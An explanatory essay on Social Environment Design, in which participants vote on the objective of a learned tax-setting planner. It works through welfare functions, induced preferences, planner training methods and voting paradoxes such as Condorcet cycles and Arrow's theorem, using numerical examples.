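# Steering a learned policy-maker by repeated voting

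## How a vote can set the goal of a learning planner

A learned planner is a computer program that sets rules for a group of people, such as the tax rates they pay, and improves its choices by trial and error. Economists and computer scientists have so far tested such planners mainly in simulated economies and small laboratory games. The researchers who build the planner usually choose its goal, such as the largest total income, the best outcome for the poorest member, or some mixture of the two. The people who live under the rules could instead choose the goal by voting, and could vote again at intervals as their circumstances and opinions change.

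*Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, proposed a framework for this arrangement called Social Environment Design. In each round, the participants first vote on what the planner should aim for. A voting rule converts their ballots into one objective, a quantity for the planner to maximise. The planner then sets the rules that it expects to score highest on that quantity. The participants respond by working more or less, trading, saving or finding a loophole. Their responses change how much each person holds and how much of any shared resource remains, and the next round's vote starts from this new state of the economy.

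The literature has several names for the planner, including principal, leader, social planner and policy-maker. The word "policy" is more confusing because it has two meanings. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) points out that it can mean a decision that sets a rule, such as a tax rate, or, in machine learning, an agent's strategy, which fixes what the agent does in each situation.

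### How the planner learns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that supplies the planner. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It does this many times and adjusts its policy so as to raise the expected sum

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent does not need to know in advance how its surroundings work. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts this with dynamic programming, the older exact method, which requires a full description of how states follow one another and what each is worth. Reinforcement learning needs only samples, and the price is a weaker guarantee: an algorithm can settle on a poor policy and give no sign of it. A vote can therefore determine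 what the planner tries to maximise without ensuring that the planner succeeds.

A planner's reward also depends on how other people react to its choices. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and followers respond after seeing it. Take one worker who earns 10 coins an hour, pays tax at rate t, and finds l hours of work as unpleasant as losing l²/2 coins. The worker's net gain is 10(1 − t)l − l²/2, which is largest at l = 10(1 − t) hours. Tax revenue is then 100t(1 − t). A planner that maximizes revenue sets the rate at 50% and collects 25 coins. If its model assumed the worker would always work the untaxed 10 hours, it would set the rate at 100%, for a predicted revenue of 100 coins, but collect nothing because the worker would stop working.

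With many participants the response is a game in its own right. Gasztowtt and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Social Environment Design, write the planner's choice of rules as φ and the participants' policies as π. The planner looks for

φ* ∈ argmax E[u₀(φ, π)],

where u₀ is the planner's payoff and π comes from the equilibria that the participants reach under φ, an equilibrium being a set of policies from which nobody gains by departing alone. There may be more than one. Fishers who share a stock can all hold back and keep it alive, or all take what they can because everyone else does, and Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, note that both can be equilibria of the same game. Identical rules can then score well or badly on the same objective, depending on which equilibrium the participants fall into.

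### The AI Economist and its fixed goal

Social Environment Design builds most directly on *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), which did not include voting. *The AI Economist* trains a planner to set income taxes in a simulated world called Gather-Trade-Build. Four or ten simulated participants move about a map, collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coin. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal rate for each of several fixed income brackets, and the revenue is divided equally among the participants. The planner can observe trades but not how skilled anyone is.

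The planner and the participants learn at the same time, which makes training unstable. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that treating other players as part of a learner's environment is exact if their behaviour is fixed but false if they are also learning. Zheng and colleagues addressed this by training in stages. They phased in the cost of labour, then taxes, and kept tax rates close to random at first, so that participants learned to respond to many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise at roughly 30 million steps. When the planner began too soon, it failed to improve.

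The planner passed an important check by recovering, in a one-step economy, the tax schedule of the economist Emmanuel Saez, whose formula derives optimal rates from the income distribution and from how strongly income reacts to tax. In the richer world with four participants, it beat the Saez schedule by 8% on one measure of welfare and by 12% on another. Rawat calls the result suggestive rather than decisive, because the ranking depends on the measure of welfare and on the behaviour the simulation allows. High earners in the simulation did learn to shift income between years to lower their tax bills, but the planner still outperformed the Saez schedule.

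Zheng and colleagues chose both measures themselves. One was a sum of utilities (numbers for how well off each person is) that gave more weight to people with low incomes, and the other was equality multiplied by productivity. At least in some economies, the choice between them affects which taxes the planner sets and how tax schedules rank. The Saez schedule always scored higher than a stylised version of the US federal one on the weighted sum, but the order often reversed on equality times productivity, especially with ten participants. The planner's own schedules for the two goals were similar with four participants but diverged with ten, where equality times productivity led to lower rates overall.

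How long the rules stand before they change again also matters. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates a tax system in which language models play both planner and workers, and varies the length of the tax year. The planner reached 62% of the best attainable welfare with 8-step years, 85% with 64 steps and 90% with 128 steps; doubling the year again added nothing. Each run gave the planner between about 23 and 47 tax years, with the fewest when the years were longest, so a shortage of attempts does not explain the poor scores with short years. The workers had not finished adapting when the taxes changed. If a vote had just changed the planner's objective, the planner would face the same difficulty, because early measurements would reflect behaviour left over from the old rules.

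### From ballots to an objective

Most of the objectives that participants might vote on are welfare functions, formulas that turn everyone's utilities into one number. For n participants with utilities u₁ to uₙ, Zhang and colleagues give three standard examples:

- utilitarian: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- Nash: u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ
- egalitarian: min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Suppose a planner can choose among three sets of rules for three participants, with these invented results.

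| Rules | Utilities | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 4, 1 | 17 | 48 | 1 |
| B | 7, 5, 2 | 14 | 70 | 2 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 |

A utilitarian planner maximises the sum of the participants' utilities and imposes A. A Nash planner maximises their product and imposes B, and an egalitarian planner maximises the minimum and imposes C. The product penalises very low utilities more heavily than the sum does, but unlike the minimum, it also rises when people other than the worst-off gain. All three planners could be equally competent and have the same information about the participants.

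The slides for the conference talk *Social Environment Design (SED)* place the sum, the product and the minimum on a single scale, the p-mean: ((u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p). At p = 1 this is the average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. As p falls towards 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, and as p falls without limit, it approaches the minimum. In this version, participants vote for a value of p, so they choose from a continuous range of objectives instead of a short list.

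The other terms come from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. A preference profile is the list of all voters' preferences at one moment. A social choice function is a rule that picks one alternative for every possible profile. With three objectives on the ballot, a voter has six possible strict rankings, so seven voters can produce 6⁷ = 279,936 profiles, and the function must assign a winner to each. Choosing the objective that the most voters rank first is a social choice function if it includes a rule for breaking ties.

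The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule, the general term for such a function, for a fixed set of individuals and a fixed decision. Majority rule among two people is therefore a different function from majority rule among three. If people join or leave the economy between votes, or a new objective is added to the ballot, the designer has to specify how the rule extends to the new case.

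### The Social Environment Design game

The preprint of *Social Environment Design* (2024) combines these parts into one game between a planner and n participants. Each player has a type, which in game theory means the private facts that determine what the player wants.

The planner's action space is the set of all rules it could impose. In a tax problem, this may be every possible list of bracket rates. The AI Economist's training instead searched over the weights of a neural network that took the state of the economy as input and produced tax rates. Gasztowtt and colleagues tested whether responding to the economy helped by replacing the network's observations with constants. Performance did not change, so fixed rates were enough in that economy. The simpler space also suits a planner under democratic control because voters can read a list of tax rates.

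A map then assigns an economy to each choice of rules. An economy here is a partially observable Markov game, which consists of a set of states, the actions open to each participant, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward for each participant, and a limited view of the state for each. In Gasztowtt and colleagues' version, the rules can alter nearly all of these parts, so the framework covers much more than taxation. Taxes mainly change the rewards, while a ban would remove actions and a disclosure requirement would change what participants observe.

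The limit D restricts how far the rules may move from one round to the next. Karten and colleagues use a similar limit, capping each yearly change in a bracket's rate at 20 points to avoid unrealistically large moves. Such a limit spares participants sudden upheaval but slows the effect of a vote. If rates can move by 5 points a round and a newly chosen objective calls for raising a rate from 20% to 50%, the planner needs six rounds, and any vote during that time may reverse the change. Under a tight D, a vote therefore determines which way the rates move more than the level they reach.

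The vote selects an objective from a set W. Whoever draws up W has a good deal of power, because an objective outside W cannot win, however many participants want it.

The voting function f takes the participants' reports and returns one member of W. It resembles a textbook social choice function but differs in two ways. Reports need not be rankings and can be any description of a type, such as a single number. f also takes the planner's own type as an input. A designer can write an f that ignores this input, but if f gives it any weight, the planner helps choose the quantity used as its own reward, and the vote is no longer purely an instruction from the participants to the planner.

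After f returns an objective, the rest of the round is a Stackelberg game of the kind described above. The planner commits to rules within the limit D, the participants play the resulting Markov game, and the planner's payoff is the chosen welfare function applied to the participants' utilities.

### The apple-picking game

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the framework with a small commons, an orchard where participants pick apples. What benefits each participant individually harms the group. In a closely related simulation that Gasztowtt and colleagues used, participants overharvest when there is no planner. Zhang and colleagues' slides show seven participants, each with a type called selfishness, a number used to calculate that participant's reward.

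The planner taxes harvests in three brackets and redistributes the proceeds equally. Its objective combines the total harvest with the smallest individual harvest, in proportions that depend on a weight η between 0 and 1. Participants set η by vote. Each reports a selfishness value, and η is the average of the reports. If seven participants report 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then η is 0.5.

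Whether an η of 0.5 is an even compromise between total and minimum depends on how the two are scaled. Suppose η is the weight on the total, and compare an outcome in which the seven harvest 20, 12, 10, 8, 6, 5 and 2 apples with another in which each harvests 7. The unequal outcome has a total of 63 and a minimum of 2, and scores 32.5. The equal outcome has a total of 49 and a minimum of 7, and scores 28. The planner would choose the unequal outcome at any η above about 0.26. If the objective used the average harvest instead of the total, the scores at η = 0.5 would be 5.5 and 7, and the planner would choose the equal outcome. The participants' reports are the same in both cases, so the result changes only because of a scaling decision that nobody voted on.

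The apple-picking game is a worked illustration, and Zhang and colleagues report no experimental results. It therefore provides no evidence on whether a planner can follow η as it changes, or whether participants end up better off than under a goal fixed in advance. Their slides list simulation, real-world deployment and theoretical foundations as future work. One of the open theoretical questions they list is "What even is optimality with a changing objective?" The AI Economist could track its planner's progress by plotting its reward over training. But when the reward changes at each vote, a higher score in round five than in round four may mean only that the participants chose an easier goal.

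### What the vote changes

Mechanism design is the economic theory of choosing rules for self-interested people. As Tacchetti and colleagues describe it, the designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that will produce it even though people's preferences are private and people will report them strategically. The classic example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Buyers then do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. If the winner paid the winning bid instead, buyers would have reason to bid less.

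Like an auction designer, the planner in Social Environment Design shapes the game that others play. An auction designer knows from the beginning whether the aim is revenue or efficiency, but this planner's aim comes from a vote and can change from round to round. The participants also play a long game under the planner's rules instead of only submitting a report, and the planner has to learn how they respond, whereas an auction theorist can often derive bidders' responses. In that respect the framework is close to the AI Economist, but it adds f and W where Zheng and colleagues set the goal by hand. Other designs use votes differently. The Democratic AI experiments trained a planner to win votes, so the vote itself was the reward. In Karten and colleagues' simulation, workers vote on whether to keep the planner or replace it with a rival.

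Mechanism design also offers a guarantee that Social Environment Design so far lacks, called incentive compatibility. A rule is incentive compatible if no participant can do better by misreporting, as in the second-price auction. Zhang and colleagues leave incentive compatibility as an open problem for their framework. The averaging rule in their example does not have it, because a participant who wants η to be higher than the group's average can raise the average by overstating their preferred value.

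## What people vote on, and what the planner makes of it

In the apple-picking game, each participant submits one number, and the averaging rule turns the numbers into an objective. They could instead vote on the tax rates, on which of several planners should set them, or on pairs of possible harvests. What they vote on determines how much they have to work out themselves and how much they leave to the planner.

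| Ballot on | What a voter must predict | What the planner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Which rules the planner will choose for each objective, and how everyone will respond | All of the rules |
| Concrete rules | How everyone will respond to each set of rules | Which rules to propose, if it drafts the ballot |
| Rival planners | What each planner will aim for and do once chosen | The objective and the rules |
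| Pairs of outcomes | Nothing, if the descriptions are accurate | How to value outcomes nobody compared, and which rules to use |

### Four kinds of ballot

Zhang and colleagues have people vote on objectives, following the economist Robin Hanson's idea of voting on values. Voters then don't need an opinion on tax brackets, and the planner can use whatever rules serve the winning objective. But a voter who wants to know how an objective will affect their own income has to predict which rules the planner will choose and how everyone will react to them.

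The AI Economist shows how hard that prediction can be. With four participants, Zheng and colleagues' planner set its highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just above and below. Zheng and colleagues think the economy is too complex to explain such schedules intuitively. Some taxes also affected people who never paid them. Only the most skilled builder earned enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. When the rate there rose, the two least skilled participants lost income too, because the builder bought less of their wood and stone.

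When people vote on concrete rules, they no longer have to guess what the planner will choose, though they still have to foresee reactions like the builder's. The Democratic AI experiments used this kind of ballot, with a majority vote on mechanisms that the designer proposed. Zhang and colleagues point out that their framework does not prescribe majority rule, and that this flexibility could help protect minorities. But a ballot on concrete rules doesn't have to use majority rule either. The number of options is a bigger obstacle. In the AI Economist, each of seven tax brackets can have any of 21 rates, which makes about 1.8 billion possible schedules. Somebody has to draw up a shortlist, and if the planner does it, the planner keeps much of its influence over the result.

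Voters can also choose between planners, as the workers do in Karten and colleagues' simulation. They can then judge a planner by its results and dismiss it if it made them poorer, without working out which of its rules caused the loss. But they let the planner choose the objective as well as the rules, and they have to guess how a planner with a good record would act in new conditions.

Voting on pairs of outcomes requires the least effort from voters. Each voter sees two descriptions, such as two lists of incomes, and picks one. The planner then has to score the outcomes that nobody compared. Even 100 outcomes make 4,950 pairs, so designers usually fit a reward model, a learned scoring function, to a sample of answers. The planner must also learn which rules lead to high-scoring outcomes, because the voters compared only outcomes.

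### Induced preferences

In Social Environment Design, a participant's type has to contain enough information to recover at least a partial ranking of the objectives. Zhang and colleagues leave open where the ranking comes from. For voters who care only about their own results, it comes from what each objective would lead the planner to do, which makes it an induced preference. Suppose that, for objective w, the planner would choose rules φ(w), and that the participants would settle on policies π(w) once they had adapted. Voter i then values w at

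vᵢ(w) = uᵢ(φ(w), π(w))

and ranks the objectives by these values.

In this example, eleven voters form three groups, A with five members, B with four and C with two. The planner can choose among three sets of rules, U, N and E. The table gives the utility of each member of a group after everyone has adapted, followed by the three welfare functions computed over all eleven voters.

| Rules | A (5 people) | B (4) | C (2) | Sum | Product | Minimum |
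|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 12 | 1 | 4 | 72 | 3,981,312 | 1 |
| N | 6 | 6 | 3 | 60 | 90,699,264 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 5 | 46 | 6,553,600 | 4 |

The sum for U is 5 × 12 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 72, and the product is 12⁵ × 1⁴ × 4². A utilitarian planner imposes U, a Nash planner imposes N and an egalitarian planner imposes E. Each voter can therefore rank the objectives by reading down their own column:

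- A: utilitarian, Nash, egalitarian (12, 6, 4)
- B: Nash, egalitarian, utilitarian (6, 4, 1)
- C: egalitarian, utilitarian, Nash (5, 4, 3)

Members of C rank the minimum first, the sum second and the product last. This order would be hard to guess from the formulas, because the product lies between the sum and the minimum on the p-mean scale. Together, the three rankings form a Condorcet cycle, which matters when a voting rule has to pick one objective.

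A participant's type can also conflict with their induced preference, so inferring what they want from the type they report can be wrong. In the apple-picking game, a participant with selfishness 0 is rewarded for the after-tax apples of everyone in view, and redistribution leaves the overall number of apples unchanged. Such a participant should want the planner to maximise the total harvest. But because η, the weight on the total, is the average of the reports, a truthful report of 0 shifts weight to the smallest individual harvest instead.

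Even with a perfect planner, a vote on objectives can have a different result from a vote on rules. Suppose a fourth set of rules, M, is also feasible and gives members of A, B and C 7, 2 and 6. Its sum is 55, its product about 9.7 million and its minimum 2, so no planner with one of the three objectives would choose it. In a majority vote on rules, M would beat U by 6 to 5 and both N and E by 7 to 4. But voters who prefer M can't ask for it on a ballot that lists only the three welfare functions. M is not obviously a better outcome, though, since it leaves B with very little.

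If people vote on objectives, somebody must also decide how to measure utility. If the planner measured C's utility in units half as large, C's figures would double to 8, 6 and 10. The minimum would then be 1 under U, 6 under N and 4 under E, so an egalitarian planner would switch from E to N, although nobody's circumstances had changed. The Nash planner would still choose N, because doubling C's figures multiplies all three products by four. The utilitarian planner would also keep its choice, though a large enough change of scale could alter it.

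### Voters who care about inequality

Some voters care about more than their own results. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, study how to divide goods among people who dislike inequality. In the standard approach, the designer asks people how much they value each item and maximises the sum of their utilities. The participatory approach also asks how strongly they dislike inequality, and replaces person i's utility with

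vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢIᵢ⁺ − βᵢIᵢ⁻.

Iᵢ⁺ is the total amount by which better-off people are ahead of i, divided by n − 1, the number of other people. Iᵢ⁻ is the total amount by which i is ahead of worse-off people, also divided by n − 1. The weights αᵢ and βᵢ measure how much each kind of inequality bothers i. The designer then maximises the sum of the vᵢ. Participants change what goes into the sum, but the designer still decides to use a sum, so they have less control than if they could vote between maximising the sum and maximising the minimum.

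In a two-person example, person 1 values one divisible good at 0.99 and another at 0.01, while person 2 values them at 0.98 and 0.02. The standard approach gives person 1 all of the first good and person 2 all of the second, for utilities of 0.99 and 0.02. If person 1's β and person 2's α are both 0.1, the participatory approach moves about 49% of the first good to person 2. Person 1's utility falls by nearly half, to about 0.50, and person 2's rises to about the same level. The sum of ordinary utilities falls by only 0.005, while the sum of the vᵢ rises by 0.19.

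Shirali and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more widely. The largest possible loss in total utility, relative to the standard approach, is roughly proportional to the strength of inequality aversion and does not grow with the number of people. The gain can be arbitrarily large compared with the loss. But one individual's utility can fall by a factor close to the number of people, so in a group of eleven, the person who did best under the standard approach could keep little more than an eleventh of their utility. The proofs also assume a fixed stock of goods, so they leave out a response that a tax planner has to expect, which is that people produce less when the planner intends to share more equally.

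Inequality aversion can also change the rankings in the eleven-voter example. Suppose everyone has α = β = 0.45, near the top of the range that Shirali and colleagues consider, and the planner still calculates its objectives from the original payoffs. Under U, a member of C is 8 behind each of five people and 3 ahead of each of four, and so values U at 4 − 0.45 × 4 − 0.45 × 1.2 = 1.66. Under N, the same person is 3 behind each of nine people and values N at 3 − 0.45 × 2.7 = 1.79. C now prefers N to U, while A and B keep their rankings. N then beats both alternatives in majority votes, so the cycle disappears.

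Few people could state their α as a number. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a designer might estimate it from partial rankings, which would make voting on objectives more like voting on pairs of outcomes. For example, a member of C who picks U over N shows that 1.3α + 1.2β is less than 1.

### How an objective becomes rules

The payoff table gives everyone's utility after they have adapted, but a learning planner has to find those numbers by trial and error. Gasztowtt and colleagues describe the search as two nested loops. In the outer loop, the planner commits to a set of rules, and in the inner loop, the participants learn how to act under them until their behaviour settles. The planner then measures its objective, chooses new rules and starts again. Researchers call this two-level learning.

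The worker from the earlier tax example shows why the inner loop has to run again at each trial. At a tax rate of 50%, the worker puts in 5 hours at 10 coins an hour, and the planner collects 25 coins. If the planner raises the rate to 80% and measures revenue while the worker is still putting in 5 hours, it collects 40 coins and the change looks like a success. Once the worker adapts and cuts back to 2 hours, revenue falls to 16 coins. A planner that does not wait for the worker to adapt would learn to move the tax in the wrong direction.

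The adaptation can happen before the trials or during them. Zheng and colleagues did much of it beforehand, in their early stage of nearly random taxes. Even so, after tens of millions of steps without taxes, training with taxes took another billion steps, and the participants' network received ten updates for every update to the planner's. Gasztowtt and colleagues did more of it at each trial. In two of their environments, they reset the participants to a pretrained starting point every time the planner changed the rules, and let them learn over several runs before measuring anything.

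Cutting adaptation short is risky. Gasztowtt and colleagues also tested MetaGrad, an earlier method that calculates how a change in the rules will alter the participants' learning and uses the result to improve the rules. It needs so much memory and computing power that they allowed it only one adaptation run per trial. It did not converge in any of the three environments, and its average payoff in the apple-harvesting one was 16.5, while most of the other methods reached about 45. The short adaptation may not be the only reason, since the calculation is also prone to numerical problems.

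Old trials can still be useful after a new vote, because participants respond to the rules, whatever objective led the planner to choose them. A planner that has stored every participant's payoff under U, N and E can find the best rules for a new objective by recalculating the last three columns of the table. This works less well after a long search, because most trials will have tested rules close to those that suited the old objective. It fails if the participants' wealth or the shared resources have changed since the trials, as they can between rounds of Social Environment Design.

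### Cheaper searches

Gasztowtt and colleagues tried to reduce the number of trials by using a language model as the planner. Its prompt contains a description of the economy, a list of earlier rules with their payoffs and other observations, and a request for the next set of rules. The model's weights never change, so it learns about the particular economy only from the prompt. The researchers compared two small language models from 2024 with the AI Economist and with ε-greedy, a simple method that usually repeats the best option so far and occasionally tries one at random.

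The test environment Harvest closely resembles the apple-picking game. In another, Clean Up, apples grow more slowly as a river becomes polluted. Cleaning the river lowers a participant's reward by ten times the amount an apple adds, so nobody does it unless the planner compensates them. The table lists the number of simulation steps each planner used to test its rules before it settled, and its final payoff.

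| Planner | Harvest: steps | Harvest: payoff | Clean Up: steps | Clean Up: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36,000 | 46.4 | 90,000 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51,000 | 44.4 | 89,000 | 39.2 |
| AI Economist | 984,000 | 44.7 | 2,465,000 | 43.9 |
| ε-greedy | 587,000 | 44.0 | 2,003,000 | 38.2 |

These counts exclude the steps participants spent adapting, which were the same in every trial within an environment for every planner except MetaGrad. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and the language models needed three test runs per trial while the AI Economist needed one. In Harvest, GPT-4o mini therefore settled after about 12 trials and the AI Economist after about 980. Because participants adapted again in each trial, the real saving in steps is larger than the table suggests.

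In Harvest, the faster search did not reduce quality. In Clean Up, GPT-4o mini ended 19% below the AI Economist and Gemini 11% below. The best incentives included a high payment for cleaning, about 2.75, but Gemini often stopped near 2. Its responses suggested that it avoided setting any incentive to an extreme, especially when the rewarded action did not itself produce apples. Gasztowtt and colleagues also found that language models tended to make small adjustments to earlier rules when a larger change would have been better. Current models are far stronger, so the gap in Clean Up may have closed. Both models did markedly worse in every environment without the description in the prompt. Using a description could be an advantage for a planner that takes its objective from a vote, because a designer could state the new objective in words, but these experiments never changed the objective partway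 through.

Another way to save trials is to train the planner on a learned model of the participants. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers a hidden trait for each participant, such as skill or taste, from complete runs. The system uses these traits to predict how the participants will respond to new rules, and generates simulated runs from the predictions. The planner then trains on the real and simulated runs together. A second network learns to estimate the traits from partial runs, so that estimates are available while a run is still under way.

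The method reached a set level of performance in fewer steps than its rivals and finished with the highest reward in two tasks: placing five facilities for eight people on a grid, and sorting four workers into teams. In the AI Economist's tax economy, with four participants, it roughly matched the productivity of a planner trained without such a model and achieved higher equality. Another planner with a learned model, but no inferred traits, increased equality only by greatly reducing productivity. Imagined runs are most reliable for rules similar to those already tried. If a vote moved the planner towards very different rules, the model would have little data on which to base its predictions.

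Both methods worked with at most eight participants. To reach larger populations, Mi and colleagues (2025), whose work Rawat surveys, let each simulated household respond to the distribution of everyone else's behaviour instead of tracking the others one by one. Computation then grows in proportion to the number of households rather than its square. They trained a tax planner with 1,000 households, and in their simulation output per person was four times as high as under the Saez schedule. Training still alternates between the households and the planner, with each held fixed while the other learns.

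### Voting for an unfinished planner

If a planner stops improving before it has found the best rules, the objective voters choose may not produce the outcome they expect.

Suppose the planner in the eleven-voter example has tried U and N but has not discovered E. It still imposes U to maximize the sum and N to maximize the product. It also imposes N to maximize the minimum, because the worst-off person gets 3 under N and only 1 under U. If the voters choose between the sum and the minimum, and believe that the minimum leads to E, B and C vote for the minimum and it wins by 6 to 5. The planner then imposes N, although seven of the eleven voters, all of A and C, would have been better off under U. If the members of C had known what the planner would do, they would have voted for the sum, which would have won by 7 to 4.

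In a vote on outcomes, E would beat U by 6 to 5 whether or not the planner had found a way to achieve it. If the planner then failed to deliver E, everyone could see the failure. After a vote on objectives, the planner can accurately report that N has the highest minimum of any rules it has found, and voters who have never seen E cannot easily tell that the planner has missed it.

Planners do change their rules in this way as they learn. Between 250 million and a billion steps of training, the AI Economist's planner raised its tax rates on incomes of 0 to 9 and 39 to 160 coins, and incomes after tax became more equal, although its objective stayed the same. Voters who had judged that objective by the earlier taxes would have underestimated how much it redistributes. A planner may also be worse at pursuing some objectives than others, and a vote for one of those would achieve less than the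 formula would lead voters to expect.

The designer could train the planner on every objective before the vote and publish the rules it found, with the payoffs for each group. C would then see that the minimum currently leads to N, and could vote accordingly. For a few objectives, this might take only a few training runs. For a continuous range such as the p-mean, the designer would need to sample values. Rawat describes something close to this in a climate model called JUSTICE. Biswas and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy for each of 100 weightings of global temperature against economic output, and kept the policies that no other beat on both counts. Voters could choose from a list like that by looking at the results, provided that the simulated participants behave like the real ones.

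## Combining ballots into one objective

The eleven voters in the payoff table have different favourites, so a voting rule has to turn their ballots into one objective for the planner. Here U, N and E also stand for the objectives that lead to the rules with those names. U is the sum, N is the product and E is the minimum. The five members of A still rank them U > N > E, the four members of B rank them N > E > U, and the two members of C rank them E > U > N.

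If the voters compare the objectives two at a time, majorities prefer U to N (7 to 4), N to E (9 to 2) and E to U (6 to 5). These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Whichever objective the planner receives, most voters would have preferred another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

### Three rules, three winners

Plurality voting counts only first choices. U gets five, N four and E two, so the planner would maximise the sum, even though six of the eleven voters prefer the minimum to it.

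The Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, uses each voter's whole ranking. With three objectives, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to the second and none to the last.

| Objective | Points from A (5) | Points from B (4) | Points from C (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| N | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| E | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

N wins by one point, and the planner would maximise the product.

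In sequential majority voting, voters choose between two objectives, then between the winner and the third. If they start with U and N, U wins but then loses to E, so the planner would maximise the minimum. The order decides the result, because whichever objective enters last wins.

With the same ballots, each of the four members of B, the minority, ends up with a utility of 1 under plurality, 6 under Borda and 4 under this sequence of votes. The choice of rule affects their utility more than any change they could make to their ballots.

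Sequential voting can even choose an objective when every voter prefers another one on the ballot. Suppose the ballot has a fourth objective, tax revenue, which would lead the planner to rules R, with utilities of 5, 5 and 2 for members of A, B and C. Everyone prefers N, which gives them 6, 6 and 3, but R beats E by 9 to 2. If the voters consider N, U, E and R in that order, U beats N, E beats U and R beats E. The planner then maximises tax revenue, although all eleven voters would rather it maximised the product.

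### Arrow's theorem

Trying out rules one by one cannot show whether a better one exists. The economist Kenneth Arrow worked in the other direction. He wrote down conditions that a good rule might meet and asked which rules meet them. He studied ranking rules, methods that turn a preference profile into one collective ranking, possibly with ties. The conditions, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, are:

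- Unrestricted domain: the rule has a result for every possible profile. Counting ties, eleven voters can rank three objectives in about 1.8 trillion combinations.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Nondictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
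- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y. If voters change their minds about a third option z, that order stays the same.

Arrow proved that with more than two alternatives, no ranking rule meets all five conditions. The theorem covers ballots that contain only rankings, not ones that also show how strongly people feel. Garrido-Merchán applies the same conclusion to systems that combine several annotators' judgments into one reward model.

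One proof uses decisive groups of voters. A group is decisive if, for any x and y, the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members prefer x to y. By weak Pareto, the group of all eleven voters is decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating the argument leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

The eleven voters illustrate the shrinking step. Suppose A and C together are decisive, and everyone votes as in the example. Both groups prefer U to N, so the collective ranking puts U above N. If it puts E below U, A has prevailed on that pair, although everyone else prefers E to U. If it puts E level with U or higher, E is also above N, so C has prevailed on that pair, although everyone else prefers N to E. Either way, one of the two smaller groups has prevailed against all the other voters, and by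 independence it would do so again whenever the voters divide in the same way over that pair, whatever they think of the third objective.

A group with that much power over one pair has the same power over every pair. Suppose A prevails on U against E. Suppose also that A's members rank U first, E second and N third, while everyone else ranks E above both U and N. The collective ranking has U above E because A prevails, and E above N because everyone agrees, so it must have U above N. The argument doesn't depend on how the other voters order U and N, so A's preference for U over N always decides that pair. The same reasoning extends to the remaining pairs.

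Majority voting avoids dictatorship because it does not have to produce a ranking. Groups A and C together have seven votes, so they can always impose a preference they share, but neither can do so alone. The result is the cycle, so pairwise majority voting keeps independence but gives up social ordering. Sequential voting holds only some of the pairwise votes, so the voters may never see that there was a cycle. With four objectives, it can also violate Pareto.

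Plurality and Borda always produce a ranking, but they violate independence. Under plurality, U leads E by five first choices to two. If B's members swapped N and E on their ballots, every voter would still order U and E as before, but E would lead U by six to five. Under Borda, N leads U by 13 to 12. If B's members swapped E and U instead, every voter would still order N and U as before, but U would lead N by 16 to 13.

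### Which condition to give up

A designer who has to drop one condition might start with independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Gerry Mackie based on the 2000 US presidential election. Independence requires the comparison of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, although Nader was on the ballot. Those opinions may contain useful information. B's members place E between N and U, which suggests a wide gap between N and U, and their utilities of 6, 4 and 1 confirm it. Borda gives that gap two points. But a ranking is an unreliable guide to the size of a gap. Borda gives only one point to the gap between the top two choices of A's members, although that gap is larger than B's whole range.

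There is a practical argument for independence when the planner is still learning. Suppose the voters rank all three objectives, Borda selects N, and the designer then finds that the planner cannot pursue E. If the designer removes E from the ballots and recounts, U beats N by 7 to 4. Including E would have changed the choice between N and U, even though the planner could never pursue E. Arrow argued from a similar case, in which a candidate dies after the poll. Critics replied that the death changes the available options but not anyone's preferences, so the case does not quite support the condition as he stated it. It still counts against Borda for a planner whose abilities are uncertain.

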